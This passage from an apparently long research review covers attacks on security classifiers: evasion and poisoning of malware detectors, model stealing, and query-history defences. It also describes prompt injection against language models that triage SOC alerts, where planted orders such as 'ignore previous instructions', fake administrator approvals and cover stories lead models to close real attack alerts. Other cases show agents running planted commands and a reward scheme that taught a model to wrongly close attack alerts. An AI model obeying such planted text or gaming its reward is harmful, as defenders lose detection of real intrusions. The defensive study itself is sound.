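Without extra defences, an attacker who knew the model's parameters and changed its input features succeeded every time, but did not produce working files. A more realistic attacker, who altered real malicious programs and saw only the detector's scores, succeeded 13 per cent of the time. When Li and colleagues added altered versions of the recent malware to the training data, the realistic attack's success rate fell to 5.1 per cent, with little loss in ordinary detection. Adding altered versions of the older malware as well reduced it to 3.2 per cent, but detection of ordinary malware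 fell by 32 to 44 per cent and training took almost 77 times as long. Training against one of the two attacks gave no protection against the other.

This study of evasion shows that regular adaptation alone doesn't make a detector hard to fool, and that defenders can also retrain on attacks they have produced themselves. It does not show whether AdvDA resists poisoning, because the attackers could not influence the training data. Relying on a few recent labels is a concern because, if a company labels only 100 new files a month, one poisoned file makes up 1 per cent of them.

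### Vetting the data and going back

The most general defence is to remove suspicious data before training, but how well this works depends partly on the data. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) calculated approximate limits on the damage an attacker could do after a defender had removed outliers, or points unusually far from the rest. The defence held up well on two of their datasets, but on a third, 3 per cent poisoned data raised the error rate from 12 to 23 per cent. Operators therefore have to test a vetting rule on their own organisation's data. A rule that removes everything unusual will also remove new kinds of legitimate software, which the detector most needs to learn about.

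Vetting will miss some poisoned data, so the operator should also keep every version of the model, its thresholds and its training data to be able to undo an update. Gradual changes can still escape notice. If an attacker moves the mean by 0.05R a week, each version looks almost the same as the previous one, but after 20 weeks the mean has moved by R. The operator should therefore compare each new version with much older ones as well as with the previous one. This comparison will also show non-malicious drift, so someone has to work out whether drift or an attack caused the change.

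Rolling back 20 weeks would remove the attacker's influence, but also everything the detector had learned about new malware in that time. It may be better to remove only the suspicious contributions and retrain. This requires a record of where each file and label came from, and enough computing time to retrain the model. If the defender restores the old model without cleaning the data, the next retraining will bring the problem back. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020) lists poisoned training data among the ways attackers keep their access after a defender has responded.

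How easily a defender can find the suspicious contributions depends on the original detector. Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues (2018), in *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning*, point out that a detector with a very tight definition of normal is harder to evade, but attackers who succeed must imitate normal data closely, so their inputs are hard to separate from legitimate ones afterwards. They propose keeping some informative features out of the main model, so that attackers don't learn to imitate them and the defender can use them to detect an attack and retrain. This makes the main model somewhat easier to evade.

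## Attacks on language models that triage alerts

When a SOC receives more alerts than its analysts can read, a language model can review them first. The model receives each alert with the events that triggered it and decides whether an analyst should see it. It can account for circumstances that no rule covers, such as whether an engineer who logged in at 3 a.m. was on call, and explain its decision in a sentence or two.

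The language model runs after the detectors because reading every log event would take too long and cost too much. In Canale's simulation of a 200-employee company, one day's 422,509 log events led to 4,732 detector signals and only 85 alerts. The cheaper of two language models took 0.9 seconds and cost about $0.0008 per alert. At that rate, reading every event one at a time would take more than four days and cost about $340, while reading the 85 alerts takes just over a minute and costs seven cents.

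The model's main power is to close alerts, so it can undo a correct detection. If a classifier flags the fake invoice and the triage model then closes the alert, the result is the same as if the classifier had missed it. The model also reads text that attackers can write, including file names, command lines, web addresses, attempted usernames and email messages. An ordinary classifier turns such text into numbers, but a language model responds to its meaning, so an attacker can include an instruction to the model or an excuse for the suspicious activity. Planting such instructions is called prompt injection.

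### Combining weak signals into an alert

Canale modelled the company on Google's public descriptions of its infrastructure. The simulated company has 35 log sources in five groups, ranging from employees' laptops to production servers. The simulation includes 26 types of attack, along with legitimate activity that resembles them, such as emergency repairs and nightly backups.

An intruder might cause an unusual login in one log and an unusual database query in another, neither of which justifies an alert alone. The pipeline therefore keeps a risk score r, between 0 and 1, for each person, device and service. When a signal of weight w arrives, it updates the score with a formula called noisy-OR:

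new r = 1 − (1 − r) × (1 − w).

If an employee's score is 0, a login from an unknown device with a weight of 0.5 raises it to 0.5. A second signal with a weight of 0.4 then raises it to 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7, enough for an alert. The score halves every six hours, so if the second signal arrives six hours after the first, the score has fallen to 0.25 and rises to only 1 − 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.55. An attacker can benefit from this by working slowly, but a longer half-life lets more harmless signals add up. When Canale lengthened the half-life from one hour to 24, false alerts rose from 9.7 to 120 a day.

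The formula multiplies the chances that each signal is innocent, as if the signals were independent. Two rules that react to the same harmless event therefore count as separate evidence. To limit the noise, the pipeline gives less weight to rules that fire often:

w = s / (1 + f/10),

where s is the signal's original score and f is how many times a day the rule fires. A signal with a score of 0.6 has a weight of 0.5 if its rule fires twice a day, but only 0.1 if it fires 50 times. Compared with a milder discount, this reduced false alerts from 290 to 30 a day without losing any attacks overall.

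The pipeline can also spread risk between linked people, devices and services by adding 40 per cent of a signal's weight to the score of everything directly linked to its source. With at most ten false alerts allowed a day, this raised recall from 62 to 81 per cent on attacks that left traces in at least two of the five groups of logs, but only from 63 to 66 per cent on attacks confined to one group.

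Discounting frequent signals can cause missed attacks when a company installs a lot of new software. With 300 harmless new programs a day, the rule that flags programs nobody has run before fired so often that recall on attacks using new malicious programs fell from 70 to 5 per cent. Adding a static classifier that scored each new program raised recall to 95 per cent, with only a few false alerts a day.

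That worked only while the harmless programs came from familiar toolchains, the compilers and related tools that turn source code into a program. With 3,000 new programs a day from an unfamiliar toolchain, the classifier raised 539 false alerts a day, compared with 5.3 for familiar ones. Canale found that the raw-byte model MalConv had partly learned to recognise toolchains instead of malware. A model that used headers and other structural features did much better. Feeding the classifier's score into the combined risk score prevented the surge in false alerts, but the pipeline then found only 49 per cent of these attacks, because it discounted frequent signals, including the classifier's.

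### How many attacks the model closes

Canale first gave the language model authority over every alert. The model received up to 25 events and background information, such as the person's role and usual working hours. It answered "malicious", "benign" or "needs review", with a confidence between 0 and 1. A benign verdict with a confidence of at least 0.7 closed the alert. The table compares two of Google's models in a simulated two-day period:

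| | No language model | Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | Gemini 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alerts a day | 32.7 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| Alerts showing an attack that the model closed | – | 31 of 59 | 21 of 59 |
| Detected attacks left with no alert | – | 17 of 39 | 12 of 39 |
| Share of all attacks that reached analysts | 53% | 30% | 37% |

The models removed about 90 per cent of the false alerts, but they also closed every alert for 31 to 44 per cent of the attacks that the earlier stages had detected. The number of attacks left with no alert is a better measure of the damage than the number of closed alerts, which is higher because one attack can raise several alerts. If a model closes one alert about a stolen account but leaves another open, an analyst can still find the intrusion.

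Planted text probably explains few of these losses. Canale had put it in a tenth of the fields that attackers could write to, but in a separate test such text rarely made either model close an attack. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem. The researchers replayed four days of company logs containing a multi-stage attack. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 model 1,247 alerts, of which 225 came from the attack, and let it search the logs for evidence. They tried five ways of organising the investigation, including a single pass, a majority vote among three investigations and a review of the model's own conclusion. With every approach, the model dismissed at least 40.4 per cent of the attack alerts.

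The model often treated an empty search as evidence that nothing was wrong. When no search returned any records, four of the five approaches dismissed at least 88 per cent of the attack alerts. But a search can come back empty because the model looked at the wrong computer or the wrong hour. An attacker could exploit this by working where the logs are sparse, without writing anything for the model to read. Asking the model to review its own conclusion didn't help. In one approach, the review corrected 16 wrong decisions but reversed 79 correct ones.

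Tsegai and colleagues then designed a system that separates these tasks. One agent gathers evidence and proposes a verdict, a second challenges it without seeing the first one's private reasoning, and a third decides or asks for more evidence. The system closes an alert only with positive evidence that the activity was harmless or after a sufficiently complete investigation. It missed 3.1 per cent of the attack alerts and sent 18.4 per cent of all alerts to analysts. Since 18 per cent of all alerts were attacks, few of those it sent were false alarms. However, the researchers designed the system after studying errors on the same alerts, and 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two kinds of web scanning, so it may do less well on other attacks.

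Newer models have done better on small sets of alerts. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), GPT-5 judged 34 of 35 alerts correctly, missing one of the five real attacks. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 also missed one of those five, but on another set it found every attack and cleared 46 of 50 false alerts. These tests gave the model a selected recording of network traffic to examine, while the model in Tsegai and colleagues' test had to find its own evidence. The newer models may therefore have done better partly because they didn't have to search.

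### Orders, false authority and cover stories

The most obvious attack is to plant an order in a log entry telling the model to ignore previous instructions and call the event harmless. Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, tested this on GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, with 120 malicious log entries in each condition. The order never worked when the model had to classify an entry. But when entries falsely claimed approval from a security administrator, the model labelled 68 per cent of them benign. Ordinary mistakes probably explain little of that figure, since the model made no such mistakes on the entries with direct orders.

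Marking each field as untrusted data reduced the success rate of false-authority attacks to 15 per cent. Restricting the model to a short list of permitted answers was less effective, leaving the rate at 33 per cent, because the restriction applied only after the model had read the planted text.

Summaries were easier to manipulate. Text that imitated the end of the log, followed by a finished verdict, succeeded 96 per cent of the time without defences and 27 to 75 per cent of the time with them. The manipulated summaries usually left out the attack or played it down. They rarely labelled it benign, so a check that looks only for benign labels would miss nearly all of these failures.

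Canale found a similar pattern with newer models. Fixed instructions made flash-lite close one attack but did not make Gemini 4 close any. Canale then tested an adaptive attacker, which was another language model. It wrote text for the fields an intruder controls, received the triage model's verdict and tried again. The successful texts were cover stories that presented the activity as approved maintenance or a routine check.

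Flash-lite closed the alerts for 19 of 46 attacks without any planted text. With planted text, the attacker got it to close 22 per cent of the remaining 27 on the first attempt and 56 per cent within eight attempts, for a total of about 34 of 46. Gemini 4 closed four of 28 without planted text. The attacker got it to close 17 per cent of the rest on the first attempt and had no further successes in three more attempts.

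A real intruder usually can't see whether the SOC has closed an alert. The first-attempt figures are therefore a better guide to most attacks than the result after eight attempts, because a first attempt needs no feedback. Failed attempts are also risky for the intruder, because the model called the activity malicious in more than 80 per cent of all attempts.

Telling the model to treat every field as data does little against a cover story, because the story contains only a claim about what happened, not an instruction. Honest engineers write similar claims every day, so the defender has to check the claim against a record that the attacker cannot edit. For example, if a justification mentions a repair ticket, the pipeline can look up whether the ticket exists and covers that computer. Pandey and Bhujang similarly recommend that a model should not advise inaction unless software can check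 the supporting evidence.

Success rates vary widely between models and tests. *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs* (Karanjai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studied text planted in network logs, and Canale cites a success rate of up to 88 per cent from it. A less formal report, Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel*, counted 362 successes (16.1 per cent) in 2,250 attacks on log summaries written by five open models. A SOC therefore has to test the model and instructions it plans to use.

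A model that can act can do more harm than one that only gives advice. In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) tested agents that read cloud logs to find faults and can run commands to repair them. The agents ran a planted command in 0 to 86.2 per cent of trials, depending on the model. When told not to carry out repairs, most models never ran the command, but one still did so 30 per cent of the time. In *Poisoning the SOC*, a poster at the DEF CON 34 security conference, Seymour adds that planted text can start decoy investigations or stop an agent from reaching a conclusion. Both would waste the capacity that the SOC added the agent to provide.

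Researchers have also found ways for such text to enter real products. Conference Intel's *Read Between The Logs* summarises a talk about a flaw that let outsiders plant instructions in Gemini Cloud Assist, Google's assistant for cloud customers, through logged web requests. Google fixed the flaw. Kerkhofs (2026) reports in *Log poisoning in AI agents* that OpenClaw, an assistant with access to email and cloud services, wrote outsiders' text into its own logs without cleaning it. Outsiders could insert nearly 15 kilobytes this way, more than enough for a detailed cover story. Neither report describes an attack on a SOC.

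### Limiting what the model may close

Canale's first remedy was a fixed rule outside the model. The model could close an alert only if its confidence was at least 0.9 and the alert's risk score was below 0.9. With flash-lite, the rule caught six of the 17 attacks that the model had dismissed, but added 4.6 false alerts a day. It also reduced the adaptive attacker's success rate after eight attempts from 56 to 30 per cent.

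The complete pipeline applies the risk condition before calling the model. Alerts with a score of 0.9 or more go straight to analysts, as do rare and severe signals such as an attempt to break out of an isolated server process. The model receives only the remaining alerts and can still close one only if its confidence is at least 0.9. The pipeline also uses the linked risk scores described above and rules adjusted to the company's normal activity.

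Canale ran it on three simulated two-day periods, then on three new ones generated after the design was final:

| | Attacks that reached analysts | False alerts a day |
|---|---|---|
| First three periods, without the language model | 61% | 17.8 |
| First three periods, with Gemini 4 | 61% | 5.8 |
| Three new periods, without the language model | 59% | 20.0 |
| Three new periods, with Gemini 4 | 57% | 5.8 |

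In the first three periods, the detectors found 127 of 209 attacks. The rule sent 102 of these to analysts regardless of the model's output, so the model could affect only the other 25. Gemini 4 erased none of those 25, but it erased four attacks in the new periods, so its earlier perfect result was partly luck.

The rule's main advantage is that it limits the worst case. Even if an attacker could make the model close every alert it was allowed to, those 102 attacks, 49 per cent of the total, would still reach analysts. Without any such limit, none would. This guarantee does not depend on how hard the model is to manipulate, but it does depend on the risk scores. If an attacker can keep an alert's score below 0.9, the model is allowed to close it.

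In ordinary operation, though, the rule contributes less than the stages before it. When Canale removed the limits on closing but kept the improved detection, Gemini 4 erased only four of the 127 attacks. In one simulated period, the same model kept 37 per cent of all attacks when it received alerts from the simpler risk scores, and 67 per cent when it received them from the linked scores and adjusted rules. There were 3.3 false alerts a day in both cases.

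The linked scores help because one attack raises alerts about several people, devices and services. Gemini 4 closed 109 alerts that contained evidence of an attack, but each of those attacks had another alert that stayed open. The adaptive attacker targeted seven of the 25 attacks that the model could decide and got one alert closed in two of them, but could not write to the other alerts. The extra alerts also create work, since the SOC has to group them into incidents or let analysts investigate the same attack several times.

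Limits on closing alerts do not help if the detectors never raise one. Canale adjusted the rules using 16 of the 26 attack types and kept the other ten for testing. The pipeline found 88 per cent of attacks in the first group but only 17 per cent in the second. The overall figure of 61 per cent therefore depends heavily on the share of attacks that the designers had prepared for.

### Training a model to close the right alerts

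A company that does not want to send its logs to an outside provider could train its own small model. Canale trained an open model with four billion parameters on labelled alerts, leaving out the ten later attack types. After one pass through the data, the model wrongly closed 36 per cent of 83 alerts about the omitted types. Reinforcement learning then raised that share to between 43 and 86 per cent across six runs.

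The reward scheme offers a possible explanation. The model earned 1 point for closing a false alert and lost 1 for closing a real attack. Sending an attack to an analyst earned 0.5, and sending a false alert earned nothing. If p is the chance that an alert is an attack, closing it earns on average

(1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p,

while sending it to an analyst earns 0.5p. Closing pays better whenever p is below 0.4. The scheme therefore rewards the model for closing an alert that has a 35 per cent chance of being an attack, which few security teams would want.

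Canale could not confirm that this caused the errors. Raising the penalty for closing an attack to 5 moves the break-even point to about 15 per cent, but it reduced wrongful closures in only one of two runs. A second pass of ordinary training worked better, lowering the share to 13 per cent.

All the trained models reported a confidence of 0.9 on every answer, because every training example used that number. The rule's confidence condition therefore never stopped them from closing an alert, and only the risk condition could keep alerts about attacks open. When the model with one pass of training replaced Gemini 4 in the complete pipeline, it erased 15 of the 25 attacks it could decide. Canale suggests calculating confidence separately from the text the model writes and checking it on alerts that were not in the training data.

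### From the simulation to a working SOC

Canale's study is a preprint by a single author, and its simulated company has unusually good records. Every part of the system keeps logs, and the tables that link people to devices and services are complete unless an experiment removes something. This favours a pipeline that combines evidence across systems. The two-day periods also contain about 49 attacks a day for 200 employees, far more than a real company would expect. With fewer attacks, false alerts would make up a much larger share of the analysts' work.

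Results on real logs were much weaker. Canale tested the detectors on 58 days of login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, which include a simulated intrusion by a security team. Within a budget of 100 false alerts a day, only one version found anything, raising a single alert that covered 19 of the 169 attack cases. The records come from one kind of log, so the pipeline could not gather supporting evidence from other systems. The test shows how much the method depends on good records, but gives little evidence of how it would perform in a company that has them.

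The comparison with human analysts is also simulated. When a person reviewed every alert, the team contained 32 attacks, with a median delay of 28.7 minutes and 76 reviews a day. When the language model could close alerts and isolate computers or accounts itself, the system contained 17 attacks, with a median delay of 8.9 minutes and six reviews a day. Two of its 16 automatic actions each day hit legitimate activity that resembled an attack. The simulation gives a rough idea of how much faster automation is and how many fewer attacks it contains, but it can't show how often tired analysts would close an alert about a real attack. A SOC could estimate this by having experienced staff re-examine random samples of the alerts its analysts and the model had closed, without telling them who had closed which.

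## Probing a classifier that is being watched

The adaptive attacker in Canale's tests saw the triage model's verdict after every attempt, which few real intruders can do. Attackers of other classifiers also need information, usually about what kind of model is in use, which features raise or lower its score, and whether a particular file would get through. Gathering it is the reconnaissance stage of Nguyen's kill chain, which comes first. Much of this work involves sending inputs to the defender's system, so the defender can notice the attack while the attacker is still preparing it.

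### Where the information comes from

An attacker can learn some things about a classifier without querying it. Google had published the exact model that Gmail used to identify file types, which is why Gmail later needed secret preprocessing. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024), a critique of research on evasion, mentions that the email security company Proofpoint attached its model's scores to the headers of scanned messages. If nothing has leaked, an attacker can send files to the real system, record the verdicts and train a substitute model on them, as researchers at the antivirus company Kaspersky did with their own detector. The attacker can then use the substitute to prepare a transfer attack in private.

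An attacker learns most from a query when the system returns its exact score, and less when it returns only a label. Many systems return neither. An intruder inside a company's network may have to guess from indirect signs, such as malware that stops contacting its server because something has detected it.

### Solving for a model

Exact scores can give away a simple model completely. Logistic regression, one of the most common classifiers, multiplies each feature by a weight, adds a constant and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. With two features the formula is

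s = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b)),

which is the same as

ln(s / (1 − s)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b.

Each query with known features and a known score gives a linear equation in three unknowns, w₁, w₂ and b, so three suitable queries are enough to find them.

Suppose a spam filter counts the links in a message (x₁) and the words typical of business mail (x₂). An attacker sends three messages and gets these invented scores:

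| Message | x₁ | x₂ | Score | ln(s / (1 − s)) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0 | 0 | 0.1192 | −2 |
| One link | 1 | 0 | 0.7311 | 1 |
| One business word | 0 | 1 | 0.0474 | −3 |

The empty message gives b = −2. The link raised the sum by 3 and the business word lowered it by 1, so w₁ = 3 and w₂ = −1. The attacker can now calculate, without sending either message, that one with two links and one business word would score 95 per cent, while one with two links and five business words would score 27 per cent and pass a filter with a threshold of 0.5. Rounding the scores to two decimal places would hardly help the defender, because the attacker would still get weights of about 2.99 and −0.95.

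A model with d features takes d + 1 queries. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, tested this and other methods on models they had trained on public data or downloaded from a public gallery:

| Target | Output used | Queries | Agreement on test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, two classes | Scores | 41 on average, 113 at most | 100% |
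| Logistic regression, several classes | Scores | 260 on average, 650 at most | 100% |
| Neural network with 20 hidden nodes | Scores | 5,410 on average | More than 99.9% |
| Neural network with 20 hidden nodes | Scores | 54,100 on average | 100% |
| Decision tree for spam, 219 end points | Scores and other details | 21,808 | 99.7% |
| Logistic regression, two classes | Labels only | 827 on average | More than 99% |

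An attacker cannot solve directly for a neural network's parameters, so the attacker trains a copy until its scores match the recorded ones. For one network with 2,225 parameters, 1,112 queries produced a copy that agreed with it on 98 per cent of test inputs. Nguyen suggested that an attacker could settle for a copy that is 90 per cent accurate. Such a copy would take about a thousand queries at most for a network this small.

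A decision tree applies a series of tests to an input's features and gives the same score to every input that reaches the same end point. Tramèr and colleagues used the exact score to recognise the end point, then changed one feature at a time to find where the path through the tree changed. The online service also accepted inputs with missing features and stopped at the first test that needed one of them. This let the attacker explore the tree from the top and roughly halved the number of queries for the spam tree.

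Hiding the scores slows an attacker but doesn't prevent copying. If two almost identical messages get different labels, the boundary, where the weighted sum is zero, lies between them. An attacker who finds enough points on the boundary can reconstruct a logistic regression almost exactly. This took about 2,050 queries on average, 50 times as many as with scores. The 827 queries in the table came from a method that repeatedly trained a copy and requested labels where the copy was least certain.

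One of these attacks copied a model that recognised handwritten digits on Amazon's service with 650 queries, in 70 seconds, for seven cents. But the targets were small, and the researchers could usually send whatever feature values they liked. A malware detector normally takes a whole file and calculates the features itself, so an attacker has to build a file for each query. Current detectors can also have far more parameters, so copying one exactly might take too many queries. However, an attacker who wants to evade a detector only needs a substitute that makes some of the same mistakes.

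### Keeping a history of queries

Instead of copying the model, an attacker can use a query attack to search for a way past it in small steps. Each input then looks much like the one before, even if none of them looks suspicious alone. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, used this similarity to detect the search itself. Their defence handles each new image in four steps:

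1. A neural network turns the image into 256 numbers. The researchers trained it to give an image and a slightly rotated or brightened copy nearly the same numbers.
2. The detector finds the 50 most similar images in the account's history and calculates their average distance from the new one.
3. If the average is below a threshold, the detector reports an attack.
4. The service closes the account and clears its history.

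The defence was tested on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 tiny colour images in ten classes. An attack that followed the classifier's decision boundary needed 14,720 queries on average and triggered 288 detections. One that estimated the gradient needed 325,200 queries and triggered 6,377. Both attacks were detected about once every 51 queries, which is as early as possible for a detector that needs 50 earlier images for comparison. Both always succeeded, but the attacker had to open a new account after every detection.

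Chen and colleagues then attacked their own defence with query blinding, which alters each image before sending it so that successive queries look different but the classifier's answer still applies to the original. The best version used a neural network to alter the images. It succeeded 76 per cent of the time and reduced detections to 97.

They also considered an attacker who wants to keep a single account and somehow knows when the next query would trigger a detection. If the service stores queries for 100 hours, waiting for the history to expire 97 times takes more than a year. If it stores the last 10,000 queries, the attacker can push out the old ones with harmless images, but that takes about 970,000 queries. At $1.50 per thousand, those queries cost about $1,500, compared with $20 for attacking the undefended service.

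Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1 per cent of ordinary images. At that rate, a customer who sends 1,000 different pictures a day could expect to lose an account about once a day. The researchers accept that a real service might need a lower rate, which would require a lower threshold and make attacks easier to hide. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, analyse this trade-off mathematically and derive upper limits on the detection rate.

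### Sharing the history between accounts

When a defence keeps a separate history for each account, an attacker who spreads 50 similar queries over 50 accounts leaves only one in each history. *Blacklight* (2020) criticises the earlier defence for this weakness and adds that comparing images in this way takes too much computation for large services.

Blacklight keeps one history for all accounts and stores short fingerprints instead of lists of 256 numbers. It first rounds the pixel values so that tiny changes disappear. It then calculates a hash for each of many segments of the image and keeps 50 of these hashes as the fingerprint. A hash is a short code that changes completely if its input changes at all, but changing one part of the image affects only the hashes of the segments that contain it, so two similar images still share many hashes. If a new image shares too many with a stored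 one, Blacklight rejects the query instead of closing the account, which would do little to stop an attacker with hundreds of others.

The history can't grow forever, so Blacklight clears it about once a day. Its designers calculated that an attacker who waited for each reset would need about three years to complete even the fastest successful attack. They reported that none of the attacks they tried succeeded while the defence was running.

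### A hundred attempts, watched and unwatched

Eykholt and colleagues used Blacklight to show how visible ordinary attacks are. They attacked two CIFAR-10 classifiers of the same design, one with ordinary training and one with adversarial training on altered pictures. One attack followed the model's gradient, and the other used only its outputs. In each setting they made 100 attempts, and the attacker had to fool the classifier before Blacklight raised an alarm:

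| Attack | Classifier's training | Successes when unwatched | Successes with Blacklight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the gradient | Ordinary | 100 | 41 |
| Follows the gradient | Adversarial | 100 | 7 |
| Uses outputs only | Ordinary | 100 | 24 |
| Uses outputs only | Adversarial | 100 | 13 |

The two defences work better together. Without Blacklight, adversarial training only slowed the gradient attack, which needed 21 queries instead of about seven. But the extra queries give Blacklight more chances to detect the attack, and nearly all of the gradient attack's remaining successes came in its first round, before Blacklight had an earlier attempt to compare. However, adversarial training reduced accuracy on ordinary pictures from 93 to 83 per cent.

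The researchers then let the attacker send harmless pictures between attack rounds, to push the earlier attempts out of Blacklight's history, which held only 50 queries. Against the classifier with adversarial training, the results were:

| Harmless rounds before each attack round | Gradient attack succeeds | Output-only attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 13 |
| 7 | 14 | 16 |
| 15 | 20 | 19 |
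| 35 | 25 | 23 |

The harmless pictures may not have caused this increase. With 35 of them before each attack round, a history of 50 should still include the previous attempt, and the successful gradient attacks still took only 1.1 attack rounds on average. The researchers also counted a false alarm about a harmless picture as a success for the attacker. They write that the success rate rises to almost 100 per cent with more than 35 harmless pictures, but give no measurements. This is plausible once the number passes 50, because the previous attempt would then have dropped out of Blacklight's history.

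The gradient results also depend on every step of the attack going through the watched system. An attacker who can calculate a model's gradient normally has a copy of the model and can run the whole attack in private. The seven successes therefore don't show what such an attacker could do.

The classifiers labelled pictures rather than malware, which also matters for false alarms. Eykholt and colleagues ran Blacklight on 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, 117,577 photographs of landmarks and 4,890 voice commands, with no false matches. But these were test collections, and real users often send similar inputs. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) gives the example of successive images from a security camera, which a similarity detector might mistake for an attack. A malware scanner could have the same problem with successive versions of a program,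 and a spam filter with a newsletter that has a different name at the top of each copy.

### Learning from rejections

When Blacklight rejects a query, the attacker learns that the image was too close to an earlier one. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) presents an attack that uses this information. The method can improve many existing attacks because most of them share some of these steps: testing random variations around the current image, stepping in a promising direction, and moving back towards the original image to find the boundary.

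The attacker first finds out how different two queries must be to avoid rejection. Suppose the service rejects no random changes of size 8, nearly all of size 4, and only a few of size 6. The attacker keeps halving the interval to find the smallest size that usually gets through, because smaller changes give more accurate information about the classifier. From then on, the attacker uses changes of about that size and replaces any rejected query with a new random one. The attacker can also test whether accounts share a history by taking an image rejected on one account and sending it from another.

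Feng and colleagues improved six attacks in this way and tested them against four defences, including Blacklight and Chen and colleagues' account-based detector. The best versions succeeded almost 100 per cent of the time against all four, including the strongest, against which the success rate had been close to zero. The defences ran throughout, and the attacker didn't need to know which one was in use. One of the four protected a malware classifier for industrial devices. However, random changes and small steps suit pictures much better than programs, so the result is stronger evidence that the detectors are weak than that the attacks would produce working malware.

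Chen and colleagues suggested that the defender wait for a random number of further queries before closing an account, so that the attacker can't tell which query triggered the detection. Blacklight can't do this because it rejects queries immediately.

Later attacks have also got past Blacklight. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* reports evading it with a modified version of an older attack that follows the decision boundary. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) describes an attack whose queries are random enough that their fingerprints rarely match. On a large collection of photographs, Blacklight detected none of this attack's attempts but 95 to 100 per cent of those by competing methods. It therefore still stops attackers who use standard tools unadapted.

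### Query histories for malware

*MalProtect* (Rashid and Such, 2023) tested query histories on malware classifiers, using two collections of Android apps and one of Windows programs. Each program was a list of ones and zeros that recorded which features it had, such as system calls and network addresses. An attacker cannot add a fraction of a feature, so the attacks copied whole features from benign programs into malicious ones. Copying whole features makes successive queries less alike than in an attack on images. It also makes each query more effective, and most successful attacks needed 100 or fewer.

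The table shows average evasion rates for an attacker who had the training data but not the models:

| Data | No query history | Simple distance check | PRADA | Detector by Chen and colleagues | Best version of MalProtect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android (AndroZoo) | 84% | 57.5% | 46.9% | 37.5% | 13% |
| Windows (SLEIPNIR) | 94% | 43.8% | 19.3% | 50.3% | 5% |
| Android (DREBIN) | 91% | 71.3% | 62% | 69.9% | 6% |

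PRADA, an earlier defence against model copying, checks whether the distances between queries follow their usual statistical distribution. It did fairly well on the Windows data but, according to Rashid and Such, raised too many false alarms. The researchers also had to adapt the earlier detectors, because an encoder for pictures does not work on lists of program features.

MalProtect combines several signals, including the similarity between queries, the number of features in each query and how often queries share them. The most influential signal came from an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress and reconstruct ordinary inputs. It reconstructs unusual combinations of features badly, so a malicious program padded with features from benign programs can stand out even if it looks nothing like the previous query. MalProtect detected attacks after two to seven queries on average.

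These results suggest that similarity alone is a poor defence for malware classifiers. They are less conclusive about MalProtect, because the attackers in the table did not know it was in use. Rashid and Such report that an attacker with full knowledge of it could not achieve significant evasion either, but they designed that attack themselves. The experiments also took place in the feature space. The researchers allowed only changes that should preserve a program's behaviour, and cite earlier work in which a little over 60 per cent of programs altered under similar rules ran as expected.

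### How much should the attacker know?

Researchers usually expect a defence to withstand an adaptive attacker, who knows how it works and designs the attack around it. One reason is that attackers can learn how a defence works when employees change jobs, companies publish code or customers receive copies of products. Another is that weaker tests have often been misleading. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed in 2018 that most of the defences they examined only made the model's gradient useless to standard attacks. The models still made the same mistakes, and attackers who accounted for this could find them. Tramèr and others reached similar conclusions about newer defences in 2020, and researchers broke most of the more recent defences they re-tested in 2025. Blacklight also withstood every attack its designers tried, but the attack by Feng and colleagues almost always succeeded.

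Eykholt and colleagues object that the usual test also gives the attacker unlimited queries. They quote Athalye and colleagues' argument that it makes no sense to restrict an attacker to a few thousand attempts. That is reasonable for calculations on the attacker's own computer, but an attempt on somebody else's system takes time and may attract attention. Eykholt and colleagues compare this to a login page, where a password does not have to survive unlimited guessing because the system locks the account after a few wrong guesses. By the same reasoning, a classifier that an attacker can fool after 70 attempts might be safe enough if the defender reliably intervenes after ten.

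Their main example is an attack that Xu and colleagues published in 2023 on a model that looks for improper access to hospital records. The attacker was a doctor or nurse who wanted to read a patient's file and made other requests to hide this. Xu and colleagues assumed that the attacker had the model's parameters and knew at least 30 per cent of a week's access log, or about 24,700 requests. A physician sees only about 20 patients a day, or 140 a week. It is also unclear how a nurse would obtain a detector that the IT department runs, or experiment with it unnoticed. Anyone with that much access might be able to bypass the detector.

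Eykholt and colleagues argue that such assumptions have distorted research. They counted 21 papers on evasion attacks and only four on defences at two leading security conferences in 2023. They blame this imbalance on reviewers who reject a defence because some future attack might break it. The count doesn't show that reviewers are the cause, since good defences may be harder to find. However, most proposed defences do change the model or filter its inputs and leave out the surrounding system.

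Knowing the defence and being able to query it without consequence are separate assumptions. Feng and colleagues gave their attacker no knowledge of the defence and still defeated it, so objecting that real attackers lack full knowledge doesn't save Blacklight. But their attacker could continue after many rejections without anyone investigating. Eykholt and colleagues reply that the extra queries at least cost money and give the defender time to respond. They also cite an attempt by Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr to design attacks that trigger the classifier as rarely as possible. These attacks still needed a few hundred flagged inputs, which should be enough to alert a hospital but would be harder to notice at a public malware scanner, which receives malicious files all day.

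### A cloud scanner and an offline detector

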